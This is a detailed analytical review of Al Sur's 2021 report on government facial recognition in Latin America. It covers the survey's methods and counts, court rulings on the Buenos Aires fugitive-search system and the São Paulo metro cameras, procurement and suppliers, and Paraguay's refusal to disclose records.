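# Al Sur's 2021 report on government facial recognition in Latin America

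## How the report was made and what it counted

*Facial Recognition in Latin America: trends in the implementation of a perverse technology* is a 25-page survey of government and police use of facial recognition in nine Latin American countries. Al Sur, a consortium of digital rights organisations, published it in 2021 in Spanish, Portuguese and English, along with a website on the individual systems. The researchers found 38 government projects. Most had begun within the previous three years, and more than 60% had no specific legal basis.

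Ten of Al Sur's eleven members collected the data, according to Biometric Update's *NGOs sound alarm over facial recognition systems' lack of transparency*. They were the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (ADC) in Argentina; Coding Rights, InternetLab and the consumer institute Idec in Brazil; Derechos Digitales in Chile; Fundación Karisma in Colombia; R3D in Mexico; Ipandetec in Panama; TEDIC in Paraguay; and Hiperderecho in Peru. The survey also covers Costa Rica, where none of the ten is based. Jamila Venturini and Vladimir Garay, journalists at Derechos Digitales, wrote the text, titled *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina* in Spanish. Its three reviewers also came from the consortium. The National Endowment for Democracy, a Washington foundation financed largely by the US Congress, funded the report, as Al Sur states on the companion website.

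The ten organisations did their fieldwork in April and May 2021. The report came out between August, when Venturini and Garay looked up the exchange rates they used to convert contract prices into dollars, and 26 November, when García Veiga (2021) entered *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina* in a catalogue at the National Autonomous University of Mexico.

### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces to establish or confirm who someone is. Every system needs a camera or another way of capturing images, software to analyse them and a database of faces. According to Informe Manaus' *Tecnologias de reconhecimento facial são usadas em 37 cidades no país*, the software first checks that the image contains a face, then converts its features into reference points and searches the database for a face that is similar enough. The required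 similarity is adjustable. A looser setting finds more of the people the operator is looking for, but it also produces more false positives, which are matches between two different people.

Fundação Heinrich Böll (2024) distinguishes verification, which compares a face with one stored photograph, from identification, which compares it with many. Brazil's social security system, for example, uses verification to let pensioners prove once a year that they are alive by sending a selfie through an app. Chatham House examines two deployments closely, including one by the Buenos Aires city police, who began using identification in 2019 on live images of public transport passengers. The courts have since suspended that system.

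The difference greatly affects the number of errors. Suppose a program wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. The pension app makes one comparison per check, so a stranger will almost never pass as the pensioner. It is more likely to cause harm by failing to recognise the rightful pensioner, who may then lose a payment. A street camera that checks each face against 10,000 wanted people makes 10,000 comparisons per passer-by. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match per passer-by is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. With 100,000 passers-by a day, the camera would produce roughly a thousand false alerts daily, even if very few of those people were wanted.

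What happens after a facial recognition match depends on the police. In April 2024, officers in Aracaju, in north-eastern Brazil, took João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old personal trainer, out of the stands during a football final, searched him roughly and questioned him. They told him only after checking his papers that the stadium's system had confused him with a fugitive. Rodrigues (2025) reports in *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* that the state government suspended police use of the technology after Bastos described the episode on social media.

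### Forms, sources and exclusions

The researchers completed a standard form for each project so that they could compare countries. They recorded the system's purpose, starting date and current status, as well as its suppliers, their home countries and the type of contract. They also recorded whether a law or regulation supported the system, whether the public had a say beforehand, whether anyone had made an impact assessment, whether the authorities planned an external audit, and whether there were records of security incidents, discrimination or other abuse. Each form named the organisation that had filled it in.

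The answers came from access-to-information requests, semi-structured interviews with officials and companies, and keyword searches of the press, government websites and procurement portals. The researchers also asked human rights groups, journalists and activists in each country. They had two months, which is short for this kind of work because a government can take that long to answer one request. In Chile, public bodies replied so slowly that the researchers could name the suppliers of only one project out of ten. Readers of the totals therefore cannot tell whether an empty field on a form means that something did not exist or that nobody had yet obtained the document.

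Several of the organisations were also opposing particular systems. ADC had sued over the one in Buenos Aires, and Idec over cameras in the São Paulo metro. Their involvement probably made disputed systems more likely to be listed than ones that had drawn little attention. It is no reason to doubt the report's contract prices or court rulings, for which the footnotes usually give a source.

Venturini and Garay limited the survey to systems that formed part of public policy, above all street surveillance and identity checks for access to rights and benefits. They left out shops, shopping centres and private banks, as well as online commerce, phones and apps, unless a person had to use the technology to obtain a public service. They acknowledged that private systems could also do serious harm. In practice, they did not apply this limit strictly. The Brazilian entries include a system that read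 passengers' emotions on a metro line run by a private consortium, ViaQuatro, and a festival in the city of Campina Grande, where suppliers donated the technology to the company organising the event.

### The 38 initiatives

The report counted initiatives, meaning individual government projects of any size and at any stage. A network of 300 cameras in 11 cities of the Mexican state of Coahuila counts as one initiative, as does a set of 40 cameras in the municipality of Aguascalientes.

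| Country | Initiatives | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 10 | Video surveillance in the municipality of San Joaquín |
| Brazil | 6 | Proof-of-life app for pensioners |
| Colombia | 5 | ABIS, a biometric database for the national police |
| Argentina | 4 | SRFP, the city of Buenos Aires's system for finding fugitives |
| Costa Rica | 3 | Biometric passport |
| Mexico | 3 | Coahuila's camera network |
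| Panama | 3 | Tocumen airport |
| Paraguay | 3 | Cameras in public spaces in Asunción and other cities |
| Peru | 1 | Gamarra, a commercial district of Lima |

At the time of the survey, 22 of the 38 projects were active, eight were being implemented, three were pilots and five were classed as deactivated. Court orders had stopped two of those five, both in the São Paulo metro, and the Chilean authorities had withdrawn an app for obtaining a government password after failures and security problems. The other two, a camera system for Bogotá's TransMilenio buses and a Chilean scheme against fare-dodging, were classed as deactivated although they had never gone into operation.

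The report lists 31 of the 38 initiatives as used for surveillance of public spaces, 30 for public security, seven for transport, and three each for social assistance and migration. The counts overlap because one project could fall under several headings. The headings also seem to have been broad. Only seven initiatives were not counted as surveillance of public spaces, yet at least seven exist to handle identity documents, border control, licences, passwords or pensions (three in Costa Rica, two in Brazil and one each in Chile and Colombia). Colombia's ABIS and Argentina's SIBIOS, a federal biometric identification system, are not street cameras either. Some of the 31 must therefore be databases, and the figure is best read as the number of projects that could serve surveillance in public places.

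In a separate count, ten initiatives controlled access to economic, social and cultural rights, such as state benefits, and six controlled access to civil and political rights, such as obtaining identity papers. These initiatives are fewer but harder to avoid. A passenger can sometimes take another route, but a pensioner who depends on a monthly payment has to pass whatever check the state requires.

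Venturini and Garay wrote that the list was not exhaustive and that its figures gave a general idea of the region. For example, they could not document any system in education, but in the closing pages they mention students in Peru who objected to compulsory facial recognition in a public university's entrance examination. In the passage on audits, they also write of 40 initiatives instead of 38. The country totals and the status totals each add up to 38, so the 40 appears to be left over from an earlier draft, and it changes none of the findings. García Veiga's summary mistakenly gives 32 as the base for several of the figures.

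### How much the list missed: Brazil

Brazil is the country where Al Sur's count can be checked against other researchers' counts. Al Sur listed six initiatives there: the ViaQuatro cameras, a tender for facial recognition elsewhere in the São Paulo metro, the Campina Grande festival, a camera centre in the Amazonian city of Itacoatiara, the pension app and a biometric check for driving licences. Two years earlier, the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, had found 37 initiatives in the country's cities, including 21 in transport and 13 for security, according to Informe Manaus. Igarapé also counted private uses, such as cameras in a clothing shop. Even so, its 13 security projects are more than twice as many as all the initiatives Al Sur listed for Brazil.

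A later count is another order of magnitude larger. Rodrigues reports that in April 2025 the Centre for Studies on Public Security and Citizenship (CESeC), a research centre in Rio de Janeiro, and Brazil's federal public defender's office (DPU) counted at least 376 active projects, which together could monitor almost 83 million people, about 40% of Brazil's population. Slides on the same study, CESeC/DPU's *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), give 337 projects and 81 million people. CESeC updates its database every month, so the two sets of figures probably come from different dates.

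The counts of 376 and six are still not comparable, because the researchers were counting different things. Projeto Panóptico's *Metodologia de monitoramento*, which sets out the rules for CESeC's database, restricts it to projects that identify people for public security. A project counts as active from the tender stage onwards, unless it has ended or is in litigation. Of Al Sur's six projects, these rules would exclude the pension app and the driving licences because they verify identity, and the two metro projects because courts had stopped them. At most two would remain, the festival and Itacoatiara.

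Later growth explains much of the remaining gap. CESeC's monitor listed about 200 projects in December 2023 (Brasil de Fato, 2023) and 376 some sixteen months later, so many of the projects in the 2025 figure probably did not exist when Al Sur did its fieldwork. But later growth cannot explain the difference between Al Sur's count and Igarapé's, because Igarapé's is older, and Al Sur recorded only a small part of what already existed in Brazil.

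The report's percentages describe the 38 projects it lists and cannot serve as estimates for the region, because the projects were not chosen at random and there is no way to calculate a margin of error. Chile had the most initiatives, with ten to Brazil's six, but this does not show that Chileans were more closely watched. Projects the researchers missed do not affect the findings about individual systems, such as the lack of an impact assessment in a particular city.

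### The 2025 follow-up

Al Sur returned to the subject with *Reconocimiento facial y tecnologías de vigilancia en América Latina*, by Xavier Ibarreche, Camila Di Lorenzo and Carolina Martínez Elebi. Brodersen (2025) dates it to November 2025 in *Reconocimiento facial*, an interview with the three for the Argentine newspaper *Clarín*, but the file's address on Al Sur's website points to August. The three worked from late 2024 to early 2025, rechecking the 38 initiatives in the 2021 report and adding 45 new ones, for a total of 83 in 15 countries.

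The increase from 38 projects to 83 in four years can't be read as 118% growth, first because the later survey covers six more countries. Its total also keeps the 2021 projects even if they have since closed, and some of the 45 additions may be older systems that the first survey missed. The methods differed too. In 2021, ten organisations searched, most of them in their own countries, and sent formal requests for records. Ibarreche describes the second survey as journalistic work with open sources (press, official documents, company data), and Di Lorenzo adds that they interviewed specialists in commercial practices. Their main interest had shifted to suppliers and trade. Calculating a growth rate would require counts of active systems in the same nine countries at both dates, made with the same effort.

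Al Sur's coverage was still incomplete in 2025, so its ranking of countries is no more reliable than it was in 2021. Ibarreche told Brodersen that Chile had the most active initiatives in the region, followed by Brazil. In the same period, CESeC and the public defenders counted several hundred in Brazil alone, more than four times Al Sur's total for all 15 countries.

Argentina allows a closer comparison because the second survey returned to named systems there. In 2021 the country had four active systems: the SRFP, SIBIOS, and local systems in Tigre and Salta. By the second survey it had six. The courts had halted the SRFP, but the other three were still running, and new projects were going ahead in Santa Fe, Mendoza and Quilmes. Brodersen's wording leaves unclear whether all three new systems were already scanning faces or were still being set up. Ibarreche also said that some details of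 contracts and operation had emerged only through journalists' investigations, so even six may be too low.

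## Buenos Aires and São Paulo: legal basis, safeguards and court rulings

Venturini and Garay found a cited legal basis for only 14 of the 38 initiatives. Most of the laws cited covered ordinary video cameras or general powers, such as checking travellers' immigration status or enforcing fares on public transport, and officials treated facial recognition as another way of applying them. Few of the rules mentioned biometric identification. The report gives three examples that did: a 2018 order of Brazil's traffic department on driving licences, the public security law of the city of Buenos Aires, and a Colombian bill that the Constitutional Court was still reviewing. Local experts thought none of the rules dealt adequately with human rights.

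### Safeguards across the region

Safeguards were even rarer. The public had some say in two initiatives. In Chile, elected regional councillors joined discussions of a surveillance system, although they are part of the regional government. In Buenos Aires, organisations could write to the city legislature about the SRFP, the system for finding fugitives, but the legislature's human rights committee never held its planned debate.

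The report credits three initiatives with some kind of audit, but none of the examples amounts to a completed independent audit of a working system. Bogotá's mayor had announced that outside auditors might examine Ágata, the city's data analytics agency. A university had supervised the installation and working of biometric equipment for the TransMilenio buses, whose facial recognition never went into operation. In Buenos Aires, the law provided for an oversight commission.

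The body of the report says that only the SRFP had an impact assessment, but the conclusion counts two initiatives with one. It is doubtful that even the SRFP had one. In response to an access-to-information request from ADC, the city said it had run tests to reduce the error rate and had restricted both the data in the system and the staff who could use it. Such tests are useful, but they do not examine how scanning every passer-by affects privacy or the freedom to attend a protest. A city prosecutor who defended the SRFP in court later conceded that nobody had assessed its effect on privacy before the launch.

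### How the SRFP found people

Much of what is known about the SRFP comes from the lawsuit against it. The appeal ruling, Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC's *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (2023), contains the fullest account of the city's defence.

The search began with CONARC, a national database of people wanted by the courts. *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026) describes how the system automatically took identity card numbers from CONARC, used them to obtain biometric data from RENAPER, the national population registry, and loaded the results into its search engine, without anyone monitoring the process. Selected cameras then compared passing faces with the loaded ones. The city's licence covered 300 cameras at a time, and the police could change which ones. A match set off an alarm at the police monitoring centre, which sent officers to stop the person, according to Future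 of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional*. The city told the court that officers then confirmed the person's identity and consulted the judge handling the case before making an arrest.

The SRFP started on 25 April 2019 under a resolution of the city's justice and security ministry. The legislature passed Law 6,339, which regulates the system, only in October 2020. By then the system had been off for about six months because pandemic masks hid people's faces. The law created the oversight commission, which consists of the chairs of the legislature's justice and security committees and three other members. The commission can call in specialists and civil society groups.

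Officials presented the SRFP as a way to make the police more efficient and the public safer. Caeiro (2022), in *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America*, quotes Argentina's transport minister, who said at the launch that 82% of passengers already felt safe on trains and would now feel safer. In November 2021 the city told the court that the system had led to 2,048 people being brought before the courts for alleged offences ranging from murder and sexual abuse to theft, drug crimes and fraud.

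Emmanuel Ferrario, the city's deputy head of government, described the same arrests as the capture of more than 2,000 murderers and rapists, in a Twitter post reported in El Cronista's *El vicejefe de Gobierno porteño cruzó a Milei*. He was answering Javier Milei, then a national deputy and now president, who had shared parts of a ruling against the system. The city's own list of offences contradicts Ferrario. The total also does not show how much the cameras added, because the police might have found some of these people anyway.

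### Errors in the fugitive list

Police arrested Guillermo Ibarrola at a Buenos Aires train station in 2019 and held him for six days, accusing him of a robbery hundreds of miles away in a place he had never visited. The cause was apparently a data-entry error. Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina’s justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition* describes a case that matches his, though it does not name him, in which someone had entered the arrested man's identity number in the record of a wanted man with the same name. The Star's *Reboot of Buenos Aires facial recognition plan fuels privacy fears* (2024) presents Ibarrola's arrest as an example of the dangers of facial recognition, which could easily lead readers to conclude that the software had confused two faces.

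The second explanation fits how the SRFP worked. With Ibarrola's number in the fugitive's record, the system would have obtained Ibarrola's own biometric data and searched for him. The camera then matched his face correctly, and the error was in the record. Checking his papers could not have cleared him, since his name and number matched the warrant. Strictly speaking, this was not a false positive, and a more accurate algorithm would not have prevented the arrest.

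Argentine officials and campaigners use "false positive" more loosely, for anyone the police wrongly stopped after an alert. The human rights organisation CELS cited a 2019 city document that recorded 141 such cases and 1,648 people brought before the courts. If the two groups do not overlap, about one in 13 of the people stopped had no warrant against them. CELS blamed the technology for the wrongful stops, while Biometric Update, which gives the number as 140, attributes them to database errors.

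ODIA, an Argentine technology and law organisation, calculated a much higher error rate. Its argument appears in the trial judgment, Juzgado de 1ra Instancia en lo Contencioso Administrativo y Tributario Nº 4's *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (2022). ODIA divided the 1,648 people arrested by 3,059 alerts and concluded that the system was right only 54% of the time. The calculation does not work, because the alert count runs to mid-August 2019 and the arrest count to the end of October. An alert could also have been correct without leading to an arrest, for instance if officers arrived too late.

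The city blamed the errors on CONARC's staff and on courts that had sent in faulty information, and said it had no control over either. It also claimed no false positives had occurred since it adjusted the system in September 2019. The prosecutor largely accepted this defence, but Roberto Gallardo, the judge then in charge of the case, did not. He pointed out that the city ombudsman and the national office that runs CONARC had both reported problems after that date, and held that the cameras and the database had to be judged as one system. His approach is more convincing, because the city had chosen to send officers after people based on records it knew were unreliable.

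CELS also told the court that the list included children and people wanted for less serious offences. CONARC was open to the public at the time, so the children faced risks beyond the camera system. Venturini and Garay cite an October 2020 Human Rights Watch article on Argentina's publication of personal data about children accused of crimes. The city said it had helped to remove minor offences from the database, cutting it from 46,000 records to 19,000. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) gives a smaller reduction, to 33,000, after an update in 2020.

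### Searches for people who were not fugitives

The lawsuit also exposed a problem unrelated to mistakes in CONARC. According to Amnesty International, the city retrieved biometric data from RENAPER about ten million times, although the fugitive database never held more than about 40,000 people. An examination of the computers also found that the SRFP's search engine contained 15,459 people who were not in CONARC. No court order allowed the city to look for them with facial recognition.

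The presence of 15,459 people without a warrant in the search engine is stronger evidence against the SRFP than the ten million retrievals, because the city had assured the court that the search engine contained only fugitives. The retrievals may have involved fewer than ten million people, since staff could have looked up the same person repeatedly. Some may also have been identity checks for other police work or for prosecutors, which the city's agreement with RENAPER allowed, though CELS argued that the volume itself suggested misuse.

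### The court cases in Buenos Aires

ODIA sued the city in 2020. Derechos Digitales' *Amicus curiae en relación con el expediente 182908/2020-0* recounts that the first judge dismissed the case outright because he saw no concrete dispute and doubted ODIA's right to sue, and that the appeal court revived it on 11 August 2021. CELS and two residents, Paula Castillejo Arias and Víctor Leopoldo Castillejo Rivero, joined ODIA as claimants. Venturini and Garay, who wrote the report, were not neutral observers of this case because they worked at Derechos Digitales, which submitted arguments as an outside party.

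Gallardo demanded records from the city and the national registries and inspected the police monitoring centre in February 2022. On 11 April he suspended the SRFP and ordered the airport security police to seize its data for examination. La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento* attributes his decision to the detention of a woman who should not have been on the fugitive list.

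His reasons went well beyond her case. The legislature had never formed the oversight commission, and the ombudsman, who was also supposed to supervise the system, had not received the information required by law. The city had not registered the databases with the ombudsman's data protection centre, and it had not specified what tests it said it ran to reduce errors. The suspension had no immediate effect on policing, as Gallardo noted, because the city had not switched the system back on.

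In July 2022 the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case at the city's request and upheld its challenge to his suspension order, La Nación reported. But in September Elena Liberatori, the judge who took over, held that the city had introduced the SRFP without properly protecting residents' rights, according to CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the* (2023). She barred the city from restarting it until the oversight bodies were in place and working.

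The appeal court upheld her decision in April 2023 and added two conditions. Before the system can restart, the oversight bodies must have the software tested to see whether it affects people differently according to their personal characteristics. The city must also explain the system and its rules through the neighbourhood security forums and pass residents' comments to the officials in charge.

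CELS described the ruling as confirming that the city's use of the SRFP was unconstitutional, but the judges did not reject facial recognition itself. The claimants had wanted the laws behind the system struck down. The judges called this premature because the city had never operated the system with the safeguards those laws required. They also dismissed the residents' argument about what the last military dictatorship could have done with such a tool, and said courts should not replace the policy choices of elected bodies without clear legal grounds. The ruling therefore did not decide whether a properly supervised SRFP would be lawful.

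The conditions have proved hard to meet. In February 2024 a court kept the suspension in place because the parties had not agreed how to audit the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*. In August 2026 Amnesty International still described the SRFP as suspended, and JURIST's *Amnesty International decries Argentina’s expanding AI surveillance as tool of social control* reported that the legislature had not yet set up the oversight commission. The rulings show that the legal challenge began in 2020, not in 2024 as JURIST states.

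Abel reported on 6 October 2026 that the suspension had been lifted on condition that the system could be audited. This may not be much of a change, since the 2023 ruling already allowed a restart on conditions. The type of audit was still undecided. The simplest would compare the system's inputs and outputs to look for bias. A deeper one would take the software apart and test each module, which requires far more cooperation from the supplier. The SRFP has formal permission to return but cannot do so in practice until someone audits it.

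The city now wants a different supplier and a procedure in which judges would request each search, and the system would no longer automatically copy the whole fugitive database. This should make it harder to add thousands of people to the system without a warrant. It would not by itself prevent another case like Ibarrola's, because a judge could also approve a record with the wrong identity number.

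### The São Paulo metro

The dispute in São Paulo began with emotion-reading cameras that ViaQuatro ran from March to September 2018 on the metro line it operates. According to Chatham House, their purpose was to place advertisements in front of passengers. Such a system does not need to identify anyone, so it falls outside the usual definition of facial recognition, although Al Sur included it. The cameras still analysed the faces of commuters who had little choice about passing them.

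The consumer institute Idec sued ViaQuatro in 2018, and a court order ended the use of the cameras. In 2021 a judge ordered the company to pay 100,000 reais in damages for using the technology without passengers' consent. São Paulo's appeal court upheld the judgment in 2023 and raised the damages to 500,000 reais.

The second case concerned a contract that the city's metro company awarded in 2019 for a camera system with facial recognition on other lines. Venturini and Garay wrote that a court had stopped this project, as one had stopped ViaQuatro's cameras, but this was wrong when the report came out in 2021. Their footnote links to an article about the ViaQuatro case, in which a metro company was penalised for using facial recognition without consent. In 2020, Idec, public defenders and other groups had sought the disclosure of documents about the new system and its risks. A judge did not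 provisionally bar facial recognition under the contract until March 2022.

Neither São Paulo case involved arrests. For arrests, the report cites figures from elsewhere in Brazil, according to which 90% of 151 people arrested through facial recognition were Black. The Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network of Brazilian research groups, collected the cases in 2019, but it knew the race of only 42 of the 151 people, and the 90% refers to the 38 of those 42 who were Black.

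Even a complete count would not show that the software was worse at recognising Black faces, because many of the arrests may have followed correct matches. The proportion also depends on whom the courts list as wanted and where the police put their cameras. To separate these causes, researchers would need the rate of wrong matches for each group, which is close to what the Buenos Aires appeal court ordered for the SRFP. The Brazilian figure is a good reason to run such a test.

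Unlike most of the 38 initiatives, the one in Buenos Aires had a law that dealt with facial recognition and specified who would supervise it. But the legislature passed that law a year and a half after the cameras had started scanning, then left the oversight commission unformed for almost six years. The courts also acted only after the systems had been in use. In São Paulo, ViaQuatro had been reading passengers' faces for about six months when a judge stopped it. In Buenos Aires, the SRFP had run for nearly a year and been idle for two more before Judge Gallardo suspended it.

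## How governments bought the systems, from whom, and what they kept secret

### Local contractors and foreign software

Venturini and Garay found that local firms often won the contracts and installed the equipment, while the software that compares faces generally came from abroad. Buenos Aires, for example, awarded the SRFP contract to an Argentine company, Danaide, for about 1.5 million dollars. The system runs on UltraIP, which the Russian company NtechLab reportedly developed. According to press reports, the same software runs on more than 3,000 cameras in Russia.

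Some projects involved subcontractors. For ABIS, the biometric database of Colombia's national police, a consortium of two Colombian firms called Tecnocom won a contract worth about $2.9 million. It then hired the French company Idemia to work on the fingerprint records and Spain's Herta Security to transfer photographs and install its own programs. Subcontracting complicates audits like the one ordered in Buenos Aires, because the company that signed the contract may not control the code auditors need to examine.

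The international digital rights organisation Access Now reached a similar conclusion in 2021 about Argentina, Brazil and Ecuador. According to its report *Surveillance Tech in Latin America*, most of the region's biometric surveillance technology came from companies in Israel, China, Japan, Britain, France and the United States, and governments bought it directly or through a network of resellers. ADC, the Argentine member of Al Sur, worked on both Access Now's study and Al Sur's, so the two are not fully independent. Caeiro attributes local governments' purchases of facial recognition partly to fear of crime, too much faith in technical solutions, and skilful marketing by surveillance companies, many of them foreign.

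### Tenders and direct awards

Governments most often bought the systems through public tenders, according to Al Sur's companion website, which gives no figure. In the Argentine municipality of Tigre, for example, the local subsidiary of Japan's NEC won tenders in 2018, 2019 and 2020. But purchases made by tender are also the easiest to find, because governments publish tender notices. Venturini and Garay note that many projects became known through these notices, so tenders probably make up a larger share of their list than of actual purchases.

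Records can be unclear even when a government holds a tender. Costa Rica's migration authority said it had already chosen a consortium for a biometric migration system with a budget of about 5.3 million dollars, but the state procurement system showed the bids as still under evaluation.

The Mexican state of Coahuila gave the Chinese camera manufacturer Dahua a direct award of 600 million pesos, about 29.5 million dollars, to install and maintain a system with 300 facial recognition cameras in 11 cities. The state presented the project soon after its governor met the company in China, and Dahua's chief executive attended the launch. These contacts show that Dahua had access to the governor, but they are not evidence of corruption.

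The price works out to almost 100,000 dollars for each of the 300 cameras, which is probably misleading. In January 2019 Coahuila's governor was negotiating a five-year, 30-million-dollar contract for 1,100 cameras that would recognise faces and vehicles, according to Biometric Update's *Mexican state of Coahuila to deploy 1,100 cameras with facial recognition*. The price hardly changed, so the 300 may be only the cameras in a larger order that can recognise faces, or the state may have received far fewer cameras for the same money.

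Dahua told the press that it had "tropicalised" its algorithms to recognise the "Mexican phenotype". Venturini and Garay took this to suggest that the company had been able to train its software on data about Mexicans. That is possible, but Dahua could have obtained photographs elsewhere, and the remark may have been little more than a sales pitch. A more concrete concern is that in 2019 the state intended to connect the cameras to a national criminal database and to the database of the electoral institute, which issues the voter cards that Mexicans use as identification. Venturini and Garay do not report whether it made either connection.

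In Aguascalientes, the direct award itself may have been illegal. The Mexican company SYM Servicios Integrales was given a contract worth about 36 million dollars for a command centre and a camera system. The award relied on two exceptions in the state's procurement law, one for when no equivalent product is available and one for when a tender could reveal confidential information. Venturini and Garay object that other authorities had put comparable projects out to tender, which weakens both justifications. However, Venturini and Garay cite no ruling on the contract.

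In 2019 the Argentine province of Salta dismissed its supplier, Datandhome, for serious failures in installing the cameras, and hired Nubicom, which had been providing the network connection, by direct award. The local press reported that the province had used an emergency procedure without explaining the emergency, and that Nubicom charged up to 440,000 dollars a month. Datandhome sued the province for six million dollars over unpaid bills.

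Venturini and Garay converted contract values to dollars at August 2021 exchange rates, so older contracts in currencies that had since lost value look cheaper than they were.

### Bogotá, Panama and Lima

Bogotá bought the cameras for its TransMilenio buses through an agreement between public bodies. In 2015 the city agreed to pay 11.8 billion pesos, or about 3.1 million dollars, to Emtel, a utility company with public and private owners. Emtel then hired a private Colombian firm to supply the cameras, lighting, network equipment and screens.

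Facial recognition never worked on the buses because the city had no database of photographs to compare with passengers' faces, a problem officials had known about. The city's oversight office investigated two former deputy managers of the city's security fund, who faced charges of negligence for ignoring warnings that the system could not work without such a database. Venturini and Garay write that the investigation was closed in 2021, but their footnotes point to two separate proceedings. The city's security department closed one, while the web address of the oversight office's notice refers to a former deputy manager who had been disqualified from office.

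The Chinese government donated Panama's security and emergency operations centre, which has been active since 2018. Huawei supplied the biometric technology under a 9.3-million-dollar contract, which China financed with a loan that Panama does not have to repay. A gift like this spares the recipient the initial cost, but it also removes the usual reason to compare suppliers and may leave the recipient dependent on the same company for repairs and upgrades.

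The Chinese company Huawei won only one of Panama's three projects. The other two, at Tocumen airport and a national operations centre, went to the Canadian company General Dynamics Mission Systems for a total of 32.3 million dollars, more than three times the value of Huawei's contract.

Companies also give technology away themselves, as at the festival in Campina Grande. Access Now's *Made abroad, deployed at home* accuses some of them of using "free" systems to run tests on thousands of people without their knowledge. Venturini and Garay give no evidence that this happened in Campina Grande.

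The Peruvian company Desarrollos Terrestres agreed to install cameras and provide a monitoring system in Gamarra, the commercial district of Lima. Instead of paying money, the municipality would make it easier to install telecommunications networks in the district. The company signed similar agreements with other municipalities in Lima. Because neither side of the exchange has a price, residents cannot tell whether their municipality got a good deal.

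### Charges against the suppliers

In one passage, Venturini and Garay wrongly write that Dahua and its Chinese competitor Hikvision were banned from operating in the United States. A 2018 law barred US federal agencies from buying the two companies' video surveillance equipment for security purposes. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put both on its Entity List for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in China's Xinjiang region, and American companies have since needed a licence to export goods or technology to them. Neither measure stopped Dahua or Hikvision from selling cameras to private customers. In November 2022, after the report came out, the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of their surveillance equipment for sale.

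Later in the report, Venturini and Garay describe the two companies more accurately as having been sanctioned. The listing was a government decision, not a court verdict, but it is stronger evidence than the press report behind the other charge against Dahua, that its software could pick out Uyghurs by their faces. Venturini and Garay also write that Norway sanctioned Hikvision in 2020, but the only article they cite is about the American listing of 2019. They mention Hikvision as a supplier in Mexico too, but do not include it in their list of suppliers for the three Mexican initiatives.

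Amnesty International criticised Idemia for exporting surveillance technology to China. Kenya's parliament blamed the company for problems in the 2017 general election, cancelled its contracts and barred it from new ones, but a Kenyan court overturned the decision. Venturini and Garay write that Idemia was present in at least four countries in the region, but it appears in their supplier lists only for Argentina, Colombia and Costa Rica.

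Al Sur also found that several local suppliers had links to politicians or corruption scandals. Most of the evidence comes from press reports or unfinished investigations, and much of it concerns the suppliers' business outside facial recognition.

| Company | Project | Charge | Evidence or outcome in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danaide | SRFP, Buenos Aires | Spying, alleged by former president Cristina Fernández de Kirchner in 2018 | Press report of her complaint |
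| SYM | Cameras in Aguascalientes | Selling the Italian firm Hacking Team's surveillance systems to local governments | Leaked emails published by WikiLeaks |
| Tecway | Camera centre in Itacoatiara | Possible illegality in another public tender | Investigation by state prosecutors |
| Teléfonos de México | Mexico City's wholesale market | Unjustified payments and lost invoices in another project | Press investigation |
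| TecniDidácticos | ABIS, Colombia | Irregularities in a contract for face masks | Investigation since 2020 |
| Tecnocom | ABIS, Colombia | Breach of its police contract, in four proceedings | Decisions in the company's favour |

Venturini and Garay cite no court ruling against a technology supplier over facial recognition. In the São Paulo metro case, the court awarded damages against ViaQuatro, which ran the line, but not against Admobilize, the American company that supplied the cameras' software.

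They also print no replies from the companies. Access Now and three partner organisations, including ADC, questioned companies for their supplier research but had received no answers when they published it in August 2021. By 2023, nine of 23 companies had sent information, according to Access Now's *New analysis*. Biometric Update's *Rights group urges more transparency from biometric surveillance vendors in LatAm* names Idemia, NEC and Dahua among those that replied, and Huawei and Hikvision among those that declined.

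The companies' answers were mostly short and general. Access Now found that companies described their products misleadingly, passed responsibility to others, and cared more about their customers than about the people under surveillance. They also relied on internal policies that outsiders could not check. Access Now's campaign for a ban on biometric mass surveillance may have discouraged some firms from replying, but even the companies that cooperated gave the public little information for judging particular contracts.

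### Slow answers in Chile, refusals in Paraguay

Because Chilean public bodies were slow to reply, San Joaquín's is the only one of the country's ten initiatives with named suppliers. The municipality published a tender in 2019 to improve its video surveillance. The local subsidiary of the Italian electricity group Enel and a Chilean security firm won the contract, worth about a million dollars. Venturini and Garay cite the state's procurement portal for this, so the information was available without a reply from the municipality.

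In 2018 Paraguay's national police announced the purchase of 154 cameras, 44 of them with facial recognition, according to *Not with my face* by TEDIC, Al Sur's Paraguayan member. On 8 April 2019 TEDIC's director, Maricarmen Sequera, asked for the rules on the cameras' use, any human rights impact assessments, and details of how the authorities handled personal data. The state refused outright, saying the information was a matter of national security.

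Governments may be justified in keeping some details secret, such as the names of people under investigation, but national security seems a much weaker reason for refusing to say whether an impact assessment exists.

TEDIC sued for the information and lost after six years, according to its *Con mi Cara No* (2026). Two more lawsuits in 2023 also failed. *Not with my face* dates the first lawsuit to 2018, but that is probably a mistake, because Sequera did not make her request until 2019.

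In June 2026 TEDIC, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (an American digital rights group) and the Center for Justice and International Law took the case to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which examines complaints against states in the Americas (Gullo and Alimonti, 2026, *EFF, TEDIC and CEJIL Challenge Secrecy in the Use of Face Recognition*). They want the commission to find that Paraguay violated the right of access to public information. They also want the state to publish information about surveillance technology without waiting for requests, and to assess the technology's effects before buying it.

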